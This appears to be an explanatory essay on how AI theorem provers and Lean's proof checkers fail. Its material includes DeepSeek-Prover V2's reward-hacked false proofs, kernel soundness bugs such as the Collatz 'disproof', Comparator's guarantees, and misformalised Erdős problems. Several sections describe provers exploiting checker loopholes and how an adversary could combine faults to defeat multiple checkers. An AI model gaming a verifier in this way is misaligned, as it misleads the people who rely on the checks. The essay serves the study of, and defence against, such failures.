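Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the usual precautions and found that only some would have caught the problem. Compiling the file produced no error. Running lean4checker, which reruns the kernel on everything Lean has recorded, would also have produced no error, because the theorem was missing from the record. `#print axioms` would have exposed the problem indirectly, by reporting that no such theorem existed. Any tool that checks the submission against a list of required theorems would also have exposed it.

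Rute expected the miniF2F score to change by one solution, less than a percentage point. The faulty proof belonged to the validation half of the benchmark, which DeepSeek had used in training, so the advertised 88.9% on the test half did not depend on it. The PutnamBench proofs were at first in more doubt, with InfoQ (2025) quoting Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, relaying a suggestion that they were "nonsense". In early June George Tsoukalas, who checks entries for the PutnamBench leaderboard, reported that all 49 submitted proofs had passed when he ran them through a stricter tool. The score still fell to 47, because two of the formal statements contained mistakes that made them much too easy.

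DeepSeek responded by revising its paper. According to posts from August 2025 in Jiang's thread, the revision acknowledges that the small model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems and states that the large model's output did not show this behaviour. DeepSeek also withdrew the faulty miniF2F proof. It is unclear which model wrote that proof. A participant inferred from a changed table that it was the large model, but DeepSeek had collected the original paper's validation results throughout a training process that involved both. The original paper states only that the small model used the trick "frequently" and gives no measured rate.

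### A theorem that assumed 1 = 1/5

The large model also proved mathd_algebra_275, a problem in the test half of the miniF2F benchmark, with a proof that every kernel should accept. The task is to find (⁴√11)^(6x+2), given that (⁴√11)^(3x−3) = 1/5. Since 6x + 2 = 2(3x − 3) + 8, the answer is (1/5)² × 11², or 121/25.

The formal statement expressed the fourth root as 11 to the power 1/4. In *ProverBench*, another discussion of DeepSeek's benchmarks, started by Rute (2025), Sébastien Gouëzel pointed out that Lean was treating this 1/4 as a division of whole numbers, which rounds down to 0. Because 11⁰ is 1 and every power of 1 is 1, the theorem became "if 1 = 1/5, then 1 = 121/25".

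That theorem is true. Multiplying both sides of 1 = 1/5 by 5 gives 5 = 1, subtracting 1 gives 4 = 0, and dividing by 4 gives 1 = 0. Any number equals itself times 1, so it also equals itself times 0, which is 0. Every number therefore equals 0, and every equation holds, including 1 = 121/25.

The same thing happens outside arithmetic. Suppose a statement A is both true and false, and let B be any statement. "A or B" is true because A is true. But A is also false, so B must be true. Logicians call this rule *ex falso quodlibet*, "from falsehood, anything", and the corresponding Lean tactic, `exfalso`, appears in DeepSeek's proof. Lean could not sensibly ban it, because mathematicians rely on the rule whenever they dismiss an impossible case, such as p ≤ n in the proof of Euclid's theorem.

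Thomas Zhu, who spotted the proof, noted that a rival system, Kimina-Prover, had not solved the problem. He suspected that training had taught DeepSeek's model to recognise and exploit faulty statements. He submitted a correction the same day. Harmonic's edition of miniF2F already contained one.

ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek published along with the prover, had a worse version of this fault. One participant estimated that about a third of the problems used axioms, many of them wrongly. One exercise concerns a linear function T for which T(1, 0) = 3. The formal version includes the axiom that T(1, 0) = 3 for *every* such function. Applied to the function that is always 0, this axiom gives 0 = 3, from which a prover can derive any statement. Rute warned that such problems might have inflated the model's ProverBench score, which was 59.1%, but nobody in the discussion worked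 out by how much.

Older benchmarks have similar problems. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems, and found 398 faults that a machine could confirm, including false theorems, contradictory assumptions and unsound axioms. One formal statement about repeating sequences required that no number smaller than N be a period, but its definition counted 0 as a period of every sequence, so nothing could satisfy the requirement.

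### An audit of the released proofs

*ProofGate*, a 2026 audit by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, tries to separate three questions that a benchmark score combines: whether the proof is genuine, whether the formal statement matches the original problem, and whether the problem has become trivial. The audit software inspects the axioms behind each proof, looks for banned tactics, searches for counterexamples to the statement, and scores how closely the formal statement resembles the ordinary-language version.

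The auditors examined 635 miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from the 72-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover. None contained a `sorry`, and all 635 passed the axiom check when the auditors allowed proofs to rely on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Under a stricter standard that excluded the compiler, all 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the Kimina proofs passed. The other 11 used compiled code for their calculations, as the main proof about matrix multiplication does.

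DeepSeek's perfect score in the audit is consistent with what Lean users found in May 2025. DeepSeek first released 439 miniF2F proofs and later withdrew the faulty one, which leaves 438, so the audit probably covered the corrected collection. The audit did not cover the small model's PutnamBench proofs.

The comparison of statements went less well, flagging 15.2% of the items in DeepSeek's miniF2F test results as mismatches between the formal and the ordinary-language problem. The comparison relies on software that scores similarity of meaning and can easily misjudge a single theorem. The overall rate is more believable because it is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate human experts found in earlier work. A proof like that of mathd_algebra_275 passes the axiom check because it is valid, even though it proves the wrong statement.

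### Why a rare flaw becomes a target

The false proofs are examples of *reward hacking*, which means earning the training reward by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured, without doing the intended task. The model need not intend to deceive. An unfinished proof that the checker accepts earns the same reward of 1 as a valid proof, and training then makes similar proofs more likely.

The fault had probably done human users little harm. One of the false proofs produced about 800 lines of suggestions when run, and anyone who wanted the theorem would have noticed that the search was still going on. Suppose, for illustration, that one proof in 100,000 passes by mistake. Most people would never come across one, but DeepSeek's reinforcement learning generated 256 × 32 = 8,192 proofs in each round, so a false pass would turn up about once every 12 rounds. If the other 31 attempts at the same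 theorem failed, the method would reinforce the false proof as strongly as it can reinforce any single success, making further false passes more likely.

Repeated attempts make matters worse even after training has finished, since a benchmark counts a problem as solved if a single attempt passes. If each attempt has a chance *p* of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does so is

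1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1/1,000 and 1,024 attempts, that comes to about 64%.

Some direct evidence suggests that training produced the behaviour. Xin had not seen the search tactic in any proof by the previous version, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Zhu at first thought the combination in the false proofs was a coincidence. The small model had been using the cardinal-number functions for no apparent mathematical reason, and he changed his mind when he found that they helped to trigger the fault.

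Rute reasonably objected that if the model had learned a trick for proving anything, it should have used it everywhere, but the trick appeared in only one of the 439 miniF2F solutions. Another participant suggested that training had stopped before the trick could become common. Without DeepSeek's training records, outsiders can't tell whether that is right or which part of the training was responsible for the trick. Both parts rewarded accepted proofs, so either could have reinforced it.

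Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole in verification that increases their reward. One case can't establish "any", but it does weaken the safety argument's assumption that a checker's reliability is fixed, however strange the prover is. That assumption holds for a checker with no faults. If the checker has a few, its good record with human authors is little evidence of how it will perform with a prover whose training rewards exploiting them. The same problem affects premise 1, that the formal statement means what people think it means. If a statement contains a contradiction, deriving everything from it is often the easiest way to earn the reward.

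The obvious remedy is to use the strictest available check during training as well as at the end. A participant in Rute's discussion recommended this to every lab that trains provers, but accepted that it would slow training. A strict check used only at the end would keep false proofs out of the published results, but the model would already have learned to write them. Whether this habit spreads to a model's behaviour outside mathematics is a separate question.

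### How much the flaws changed

Lean users can reply that the system worked. They spotted the false proofs within about a day of the release, and Lean's developers have fixed the fault. Very few results changed. DeepSeek lost one miniF2F solution from the validation half, and its PutnamBench score fell from 49 to 47 only because of mistakes in two problem statements. The 49 never included the 13 extra problems reported for the small model. Published proofs are also unusually easy to re-examine, because anyone can run them through a better checker later, as Tsoukalas did.

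This is a good defence of the published mathematics. It gives less support to premise 2, that the checker accepts only valid proofs, because the discovery depended a lot on luck. DeepSeek had chosen to print two of the false proofs in full, and people happened to read them closely. One participant had re-run all the released miniF2F proofs and at first reported no problems, because his tool also relied on the missing warning. Nobody could have done even this much with the files released for Goedel-Prover-V2, which Yang and colleagues found contain only the benchmark's statements, with `sorry` where the proofs should be.

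The trick was also easy to notice. As developers close such loopholes, less obvious ones are left for the model to find during training.

Benchmark designers now plan for models that cheat. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics in Lean, describes many leading models as tending to cheat. Its grading software ignores the model's own claim of success. It starts from a clean copy of the task and takes only the proof files from the model, so the model cannot alter the problem or the rules. Comparator then checks the proof against the original statement and a list of permitted axioms, and nanoda checks it a second time.

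These precautions would have caught all three of DeepSeek's false proofs, but not the error in mathd_algebra_275, where the statement was already wrong when the model was given it. Scores also depend on how strict the check is. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* reports that Claude Opus 5, working alone, solved 100 tasks by the benchmark's own rules but only 89 by a stricter standard. The gap does not necessarily mean that the model cheated.

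The reply also depends on people being able to correct a mistake later. Mathematicians usually can, since they keep the proof and rarely do anything irreversible because of a benchmark result. In Alice's design nobody keeps the proof, so if the AI had obtained its 1 through a fault like the one in Lean's front end, nobody could have found the fault by reading the proof.

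## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture: errors in the checker itself

DeepSeek's false proofs never reached Lean's kernel. In July 2026 a false proof did reach it, and the kernel accepted it.

The proof supposedly refuted the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 27 takes 111 steps and climbs to 9,232 on the way. To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that at least one starting number never reaches 1, either because it enters a different loop or because the numbers grow without limit, and nobody has found such a number.

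### How the kernel came to accept it

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a formal "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance as a deliberate demonstration. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of the independent kernel nanoda accepted it.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a thread on the discussion site Tildes, skybrian reposted much of Leonardo de Moura's account of the incident. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it to Lean's developers. They had a fix ready within an hour and released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

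The fault lay in the kernel's handling of *inductive types*, which are types defined by listing every way to build a member. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or 1 more than another natural number. A definition is *nested* if the new type appears inside an existing one, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. ammkrn explains in *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* that the kernel temporarily rewrites a nested definition as several definitions that refer to one another, in this case one for trees and one for lists of trees.

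A type such as "list" takes a parameter, the type of the items in the list. A *phantom* parameter is not used to build the type's members. When the kernel rewrote a nested definition, it dropped any phantom parameters and so never checked what the author had put there. According to the release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, a malicious program could use this gap to make the kernel accept a contradiction, and therefore any theorem. The fault that allowed the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture could also have allowed a false proof of it.

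Ordinary Lean code would not have triggered the fault, because the front end checks these parameters before they reach the kernel. Triggering it takes a program that sends the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura also points out that the mistake was in the software, not in Lean's logic. The logic's rules forbid the definition Kumar used, but the kernel failed to apply them.

A claim that a computer has refuted the Collatz conjecture invites scrutiny, but someone who wanted to deceive people could have used the same fault to prove a plausible lemma that nobody had reason to doubt. Listing the axioms would not have exposed the fault, because the short proof of a contradiction uses none, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), a copy of the fault's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The entry rates the fault's severity at 6.8 out of 10. There is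 a public wager on whether a flawed AI proof will escape notice.

### What Comparator checks

Lean's developers recommend Comparator for checking untrusted proofs. Rute had called for such a tool in May 2025, days after Lean users found DeepSeek's false proofs. He wanted people to feel reasonably safe using it on AI-generated proofs, proofs submitted for a cash prize and enormous libraries. He also wanted Lean's developers to treat any failure of the tool as seriously as a kernel bug. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, later built Comparator for a series of competitions where AI systems solve olympiad problems.

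Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, explains how it works. The user writes a file containing the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The other party sends a file containing the same theorem with a real proof. The user also lists the names of the theorems to check and the axioms that the proof may use, normally the three standard ones. Comparator then does the following:

1. It compiles the user's file in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where a program can read files but can write to almost nothing except the project's build folder. It then exports the result in a simple format.
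2. It does the same with the other party's file.
3. It compares the two versions of the theorem, including every definition that the statement depends on.
4. It rejects the proof if it uses an axiom that the user has not permitted.
5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user has switched this on, through nanoda as well.

The sandbox is there because a Lean file can contain code that runs during compilation. Comparator compares definitions to catch the trick of redefining `Prime` as "odd", which would leave the theorem looking the same in both files.

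Comparator's guarantee depends on several assumptions. The user has to trust their own file and everything it imports. They must not have compiled the other party's file beforehand, because that could have altered the statement they meant to check. The sandbox, operating system and hardware have to work correctly. Lean's kernel also has to be correct, but if the user switches on nanoda, a second kernel, it is enough for one of the two to be correct.

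Comparator also lets the user leave a definition for the other party to fill in, which is useful when nobody knows the answer in advance but allows another way to cheat. Suppose the user wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and asks for a statement called `ChallengeSolution` and a proof that it is equivalent to the hypothesis. The user expects the statement to be "true" or "false", but the other party can define it as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator would accept this, so Lean's documentation requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever the other party supplies a definition.

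### Two faults in one proof

Comparator would not have stopped a proof that used the Collatz fault. Even if the sandbox, the comparison of statements and the list of axioms all worked correctly, Comparator would still pass the proof to the faulty kernel. Exporting the proof did not remove the fault, because the bad definition was part of the proof.

Nanoda checked the part of the proof that Lean's kernel had skipped, but an unrelated bug made nanoda accept it. The bug concerned *projections*, expressions that take one component out of a larger object, such as the first coordinate of a point. A projection names the type of object it applies to, and nanoda did not check that name. Kumar's proof contained an expression that the old version of nanoda would wrongly accept, and placed it where Lean's kernel would not check it.

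Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and its fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean's kernel, suggested a different explanation for the timing, that AI models strong enough to find the kernel fault had only recently become available.

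A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped, because its treatment of inductive types is translated from the official kernel's and had the same fault. The page *Checker "lean4lean"* on Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests and ranks Lean checkers, carries a warning that the program is "not really an independent implementation".

### What several checkers buy

The value of a second or third checker depends heavily on where the proof came from.

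An honest mistake in a proof has nothing to do with the checkers, so the proof will pass only if every checker happens to be faulty at that exact point. If three checkers each miss such a mistake one time in a thousand, and their faults are unrelated, all three will miss it one time in a billion.

An attacker can study each checker, find any fault in it, and write a proof to fit. What matters then is whether each checker has an exploitable fault anywhere, which is far more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is one half for each of three checkers, independently, and that an attacker can always combine the faults in a single proof. The chance that the attacker can defeat all three is

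1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

Bringing this below one in a million would take 20 such checkers. Three much better checkers, each with a 1-in-100 chance of an exploitable fault, would bring it down to one in a million.

The figure of 1/8 is too high if the attacker can't combine the faults, since one proof has to trigger all of them. The Collatz fault was unusually easy to combine with another, because it left a place that Lean's kernel never inspected, where Kumar could put something to fool nanoda. The figure is too low if checkers share faults. If one of the three is a translation of another and has all the same faults, the chance of defeating all three rises to 1/4.

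A prover in training falls between the honest author and the attacker. If a checker wrongly accepts one in every 100,000 proofs, DeepSeek's training would reward a false proof about once every 12 rounds. If a second checker has the same error rate and unrelated faults, both will wrongly accept a proof only once in 10 billion attempts, or about once every 1.2 million rounds. Developers therefore have a good reason to run a second checker during training. But the calculation assumes that the prover finds faults by chance. A model that can read the checkers' source code and look for faults is much closer to an attacker.

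### Other faults found with AI in 2026

The Collatz fault is one of several recently found in proof checkers. Early in 2026, people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq. On 22 July, three days before Kumar published his proof, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit this fault only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. The release note *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* plays down the danger because such a program already has cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The fault did not affect Comparator, which checks the exported proof separately.

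After the Collatz case, Lean's developers reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* describes 12 changes, including the fixes for Hulin's fault and the Collatz fault. Three others fixed further soundness bugs, one of which also affected Comparator. Most of the remaining changes added checks or made existing ones stricter.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more faults, which he had found using the company's internal models. They differ in ways that matter for anyone relying on a second kernel:

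- The kernel keeps a record of expressions it has already found to be equal, so that it does not have to compare them again. Because of the way it combined these results, its answer to one question could depend on which questions had come before. An OpenAI agent produced two false proofs from this fault, and nanoda rejected both.
- The kernel sometimes failed to recognise a malformed expression when it tested whether something was a proposition. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have this fault.
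- Lean's *runtime*, the software that manages memory while Lean runs, counts how many times a program refers to each object. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a proof could push this counter past its maximum and corrupt the object. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime, including nanoda, were unaffected.

The August release also addressed a problem in GMP, an outside library that Lean uses for arithmetic with very large numbers. The developers had been building the portable Linux version of Lean with an old edition of GMP. *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* warns that bugs in older editions can cause Lean to accept incorrect results in rare cases. Lean now requires a newer edition.

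In September the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem as a joke prompted by Anthropic's much longer formalisation. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the company's staff found the fault in Lean that made the proof possible while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a text. If someone asks for a piece from far beyond the end, the function's definition in Lean's logic gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty. This fault was in Lean's own library, and the paper on matrix multiplication had already shown the same danger in a toy test.

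In the Fermat case, the proof relied on Lean trusting the result of compiled code, so the kernel was not at fault. `#print axioms` shows this reliance by listing a fourth axiom alongside the standard three. Comparator would have rejected the proof unless the user had permitted that axiom.

| Fault | Was it in the kernel? | Would listing axioms expose it? | Would a second kernel catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
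| Seven Rocq bugs, early 2026 | Yes | Not as a rule, because a kernel fault needs no extra axiom | Depends on the bug |
| Hulin's fault, July | Yes | No | Not needed: Comparator was unaffected |
| Collatz, July | Yes | No | Current nanoda yes, week-old nanoda no, lean4lean no |
| Record of equal expressions, August | Yes | No | Nanoda yes |
| Test for propositions, August | Yes | No | Nanoda no, lean4lean probably |
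| Memory counter, August | No, in the runtime the kernel uses | No | Nanoda yes |
| Fermat, September | No, in compiled code | Yes | Not needed: the extra axiom gives it away |

According to *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, all three of Selsam's faults require a deliberately constructed input, and they matter for people who check proofs from untrusted sources, not for people who only compile their own work. The same is true of the Collatz fault. Mathematicians therefore have little reason to doubt the theorems they have formalised themselves. The faults matter much more for the safety argument, because premise 2 has to hold when the proof comes from a system that nobody trusts.

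### More kernels or a simpler one

De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works, because Kumar's proof needed two different bugs in two programs. But users have to keep both programs up to date. The Lean FRO promised more testing, more safeguards in the kernel and more independent checkers.

Lean Kernel Arena already runs many checkers on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept. Its page *Test "rec-missing-ih"* lists 18 entries tested on a false proof based on the record of equal expressions. Twelve reject the proof, four accept it, one declines the test, and one crashes. The four that accept it include an old version of Lean's kernel and an entry called "parse-only", which presumably does not check proofs. Several of the other entries seem from their names to be based on nanoda,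 so there are probably far fewer than 18 independent checkers.

The fault in the test for propositions weakens de Moura's argument for a second kernel. He said an attacker would need two distinct bugs, but a few weeks later nanoda also accepted a false proof built on one fault in Lean's kernel. Two programmers who implement the same complicated rules can easily overlook the same awkward case.

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, thinks systems like Lean put too much in the kernel, making it too complicated. He opens *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, with the mock news that someone has refuted the Collatz conjecture. He adds that he is not gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and someone might find a monstrous new one tomorrow.

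Isabelle follows an older design called the *LCF architecture*, in which theorems have their own data type and only the kernel can create a member of it. The kernel provides a small set of operations, one for each rule of the logic. A tactic, however complicated, can produce a theorem only by calling these operations. Paulson (2022) stresses in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that this is an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion rather than a version of it. An LCF system checks each step as the tactic performs it, so it does not need to store a complete proof for a separate program to check.

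HOL Light, another proof assistant of this kind, has a kernel of about 500 lines, with no special rules for inductive types. Code outside the kernel constructs each inductive type from simpler objects and proves that it has the expected properties. This takes more work, but a mistake in that code makes the construction fail rather than producing a false theorem. Lean already does something similar for recursive functions, which the elaborator rewrites before the kernel checks them. Paulson would do much more of the work outside the kernel.

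The Collatz fault supports him, because it was in code for nested inductive types that HOL Light's kernel does not contain. The fault in the record of equal expressions also involved inductive types, since it made the kernel generate a faulty rule for reasoning about one. A simpler kernel would not have prevented the problems with the memory counter or GMP, which were in software underneath the kernel.

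Storing the proof, however, lets people check it with another kernel, or check it again years later after someone has found a fault. Comparator relies on this when it exports a proof and checks it outside the sandbox. In an LCF system, checking a stranger's proof normally means running the stranger's tactics. The system can record the steps for another program to check, but it then loses some of the simplicity and speed that made the design attractive.

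The two proposals work well together. In the illustrative calculation, a single kernel with a 1 in 10 chance of an exploitable fault is slightly safer than three independent kernels with a 1 in 2 chance each, since the chance that all three are faulty is 1 in 8. Three independent kernels with a 1 in 10 chance each would reduce the combined chance to 1 in 1,000. But Mathlib is written in Lean's logic, so nobody can simply move it to HOL Light. For existing Lean proofs, adding kernels is the easier remedy, though their developers still have to implement all of Lean's complicated rules.

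### Checkers that come with a proof

Tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. In *Lean4Lean* (2024), the paper that introduced the checker of that name, Mario Carneiro observes that soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong. The alternative to testing is to prove mathematically that the checker accepts only valid proofs.

Jared Davis's Milawa, an early success, starts with a small checker for a simple logic. The small checker verifies a proof that a more powerful checker accepts only statements provable in that logic. The more powerful checker can then verify the same kind of proof about the next one, and so on. Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved the whole system sound down to the machine code that runs it.

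Candle is a verified version of HOL Light. Its developers, including Kumar, used a separate proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that every theorem Candle produces is true in its logic. This proof also covers the machine code. Both projects were feasible partly because their logics are simple, which further supports Paulson's position.

Lean4Lean aims to do the same for Lean, with a checker written and verified in Lean. The verification is harder because Lean's logic is richer. Nobody could have completed it for the version that contained the Collatz fault, because the theorem to be proved, that the checker accepts only valid proofs, was false. Trying to prove that part of the code correct would probably have exposed the fault.

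Even a finished proof about a checker depends on the assumption that the checker's logic is consistent, meaning that its rules do not lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary mathematics cannot prove its own consistency, so mathematicians have to assume something stronger. For Lean, Broekhoff (2025) quotes the result that its logic is consistent if ordinary set theory remains consistent with added axioms that certain extremely large sets exist. Few mathematicians doubt this assumption.

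The developers also have to describe the logic correctly in the theorem they prove about the checker. If they leave out a rule or state it wrongly, they have verified a checker for a different logic. The checker also has to run as its source code specifies. Lean4Lean is a Lean program, so it depends on Lean's compiler and on the same runtime that had the faulty memory counter. The proofs for Milawa and Candle avoid this problem by covering the machine code, but they still rely on an accurate description of the processor and on hardware that matches it.

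Another proof assistant has to check the proof that the checker is sound, and that assistant may have faults of its own. The calculation about honest mistakes and attacks suggests that this is less worrying than it sounds. Candle's developers used HOL4 and wanted a true theorem, so a fault in HOL4 would mislead them only if they happened to make a mistake exactly where HOL4 was faulty. Other people can then use Candle to check proofs from an AI system that may be looking for faults. The benefit would be smaller if the same AI system wrote the proof that the checker is sound, because they would then be using an unverified checker to judge an untrusted proof.

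## Erdős problems and long AI formalisations: whether the right statement was proved

Even a faultless checker can certify only the statement it is given. People still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. A *misformalisation* is a formal statement that does not mean what its author or reader thinks it means, and it can happen without any bug or dishonesty.

The Collatz conjecture shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one. Kumar needed faults in two kernels to "refute" the conjecture, but a careless formalisation could make a valid refutation possible. The conjecture is about positive numbers, whereas Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and halving 0 gives 0 for ever. If the author forgets to exclude 0, the formal version is false, and every kernel would correctly accept the one-line refutation.

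### Small conventions, large effects

A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean sets 1/0 to 0, although mathematicians leave it undefined. There is no natural number −1, so subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0. That makes 2 − 3 equal to 0 and (2 − 3) + 3 equal to 3, so the rule (a − b) + b = a fails whenever b is larger than a. Division of natural numbers rounds down, which is how DeepSeek's prover proved a theorem that assumed 1 = 1/5.

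These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent. The correct subtraction rule requires that b be at most a, and anyone who uses the rule in a proof has to establish that first. Problems arise when an author uses subtraction or division in the statement itself, intending their ordinary meaning.

The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Someone might write it in Lean as "for every N there are two different primes p and q above N such that (q − p)² ≤ 4". If p and q are integers, that is correct, and nobody knows how to prove it. If they are natural numbers, which takes a change of only a few characters, the statement is trivial, because Lean calculates q − p as 0 whenever p is larger than q. With q = 101 and p = 199, the square should be 9,604, but Lean calculates it as 0.

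A convention can also make a true statement false. The claim that x/x = 1 for every fraction x fails in Lean at x = 0, a case mathematicians would say the claim doesn't cover.

### Erdős Problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems in his papers. Thomas Bloom launched a website in 2023 to collect them, and Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, a library with Lean statements of many of them. AI companies have used the problems to test whether their systems can do new mathematics.

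At the end of November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Harmonic's prover Aristotle on Problem 124, and within hours it returned a complete Lean proof. The problem concerns sums of distinct powers. With powers of 3, you can make 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13 and so on. Given several bases, all at least 3, you can add one such sum for each base, leaving out any base you don't need. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, you can make 15 as (9 + 1) + (4 + 1). Erdős asked whether you can make every sufficiently large whole number this way if the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

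Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the problem's page in Formal Conjectures, has two versions of this question. The version that Aristotle solved allows the power d⁰, which is 1. The other version forbids the lowest powers of every base and requires the bases to have no common factor.

Allowing 1 makes the problem easy. List all the powers of all the bases in order: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. A known result, Brown's criterion, says that you can make every positive whole number from such a list, using each entry at most once, if no entry exceeds the total of the earlier entries by more than 1. Take any entry x. The powers of d below x are 1, d, d² and so on up to some dᵐ, and the next power is at least x. Their total is

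(dᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Summing this over all the bases shows that the earlier entries total at least x − 1, since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The criterion therefore holds.

If the list starts at d instead of 1, each base loses a 1 from its total. For bases 3, 4 and 7, the earlier entries may then fall 4 short of x, and the argument fails. The condition about common factors also matters in this version, because if all the bases were even, every sum would be even.

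Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Alexeev believed the formal statement was faithful to the conjecture on Bloom's website, or slightly stronger. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the solution.

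In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that it answered a question Erdős had asked in two fairly obscure problem collections of 1997. But Erdős and three colleagues had asked the harder version in a 1996 paper, and Aristotle's proof did not appear to address it. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder version all along and miswritten it, though he called this pure speculation. He also pointed out that a problem can stay open for 30 years because nobody has tried it, and that he had typed this one into the website and moved on.

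The kernel checked the proof correctly and, as far as anyone can tell, the person who wrote the Lean statement formalised the problem as the website gave it. The hypothesis was probably omitted in 1997, long before Lean existed. Comparing the Lean text with the website would not have revealed the omission. Someone had to know the 1996 paper and recognise that its version of the problem required more.

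A small slip in stating the same problem would also have made the theorem empty. If the formal statement had used natural-number division for 1/(d − 1), every fraction would round down to 0, because every base is at least 3. The sum could then never reach 1, so no set of bases would satisfy the condition and the theorem would be vacuously true. A mistyped subscript, which appears in at least one online copy of the problem, has the same effect. It puts the largest base, D, in every fraction. A set of bases from 3 to D has at most D − 2 members, so the sum is at most (D − 2)/(D − 1), which is always below 1.

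Before Bloom replied, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and one of Lean's best-known advocates, had asked for caution in the same discussion. He wanted someone who cared about Erdős problems to confirm the statement, and someone to check that the literature did not already contain a solution.

A second case, in January 2026, went better. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously. Kevin Barreto operated the system, which combined OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle. The problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a + b is larger than n by roughly a multiple of log n. Without further conditions this is trivial, because when a = n both products equal n! × b!. A useful formal statement has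 to exclude such cases. People on the website's forum discussed what Erdős must have wanted, and the newer formal statement is closer to that than an older one was.

### Advice for people with an AI-generated proof

Tao returned to the subject in an online post in February 2026, when many people were about to announce AI solutions to a set of ten challenge problems. He recommended the guidance developed on the Erdős problems website over several months of dealing with such claims. He wrote that a Lean proof can give extremely high confidence if Lean is used correctly, but that the certificate may be worthless if an AI wrote the Lean code without expert supervision. The proof may use extra axioms or code that tampers with Lean, or the statement may contain a subtle error that lets the AI prove it "on a technicality". Tao considered such errors a particular risk when an AI also wrote the statement.

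Extra axioms are easier to detect than a misstated theorem, because `#print axioms` lists the axioms a proof uses and no command shows how a formal statement differs from the intended one.

People who work on these problems mostly follow Tao's advice. When Alexeev used Aristotle to formalise a proof for Problem 367, he wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", as FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* records. Epoch AI built a benchmark from 68 Erdős conjectures. It took 50 of the statements from Formal Conjectures and had an AI pipeline write statements for the 17 problems that the library did not cover. Bloom then reviewed each of those himself. Epoch accepts an answer only if Comparator passes it, but Comparator does not check whether the statement it starts from is right.

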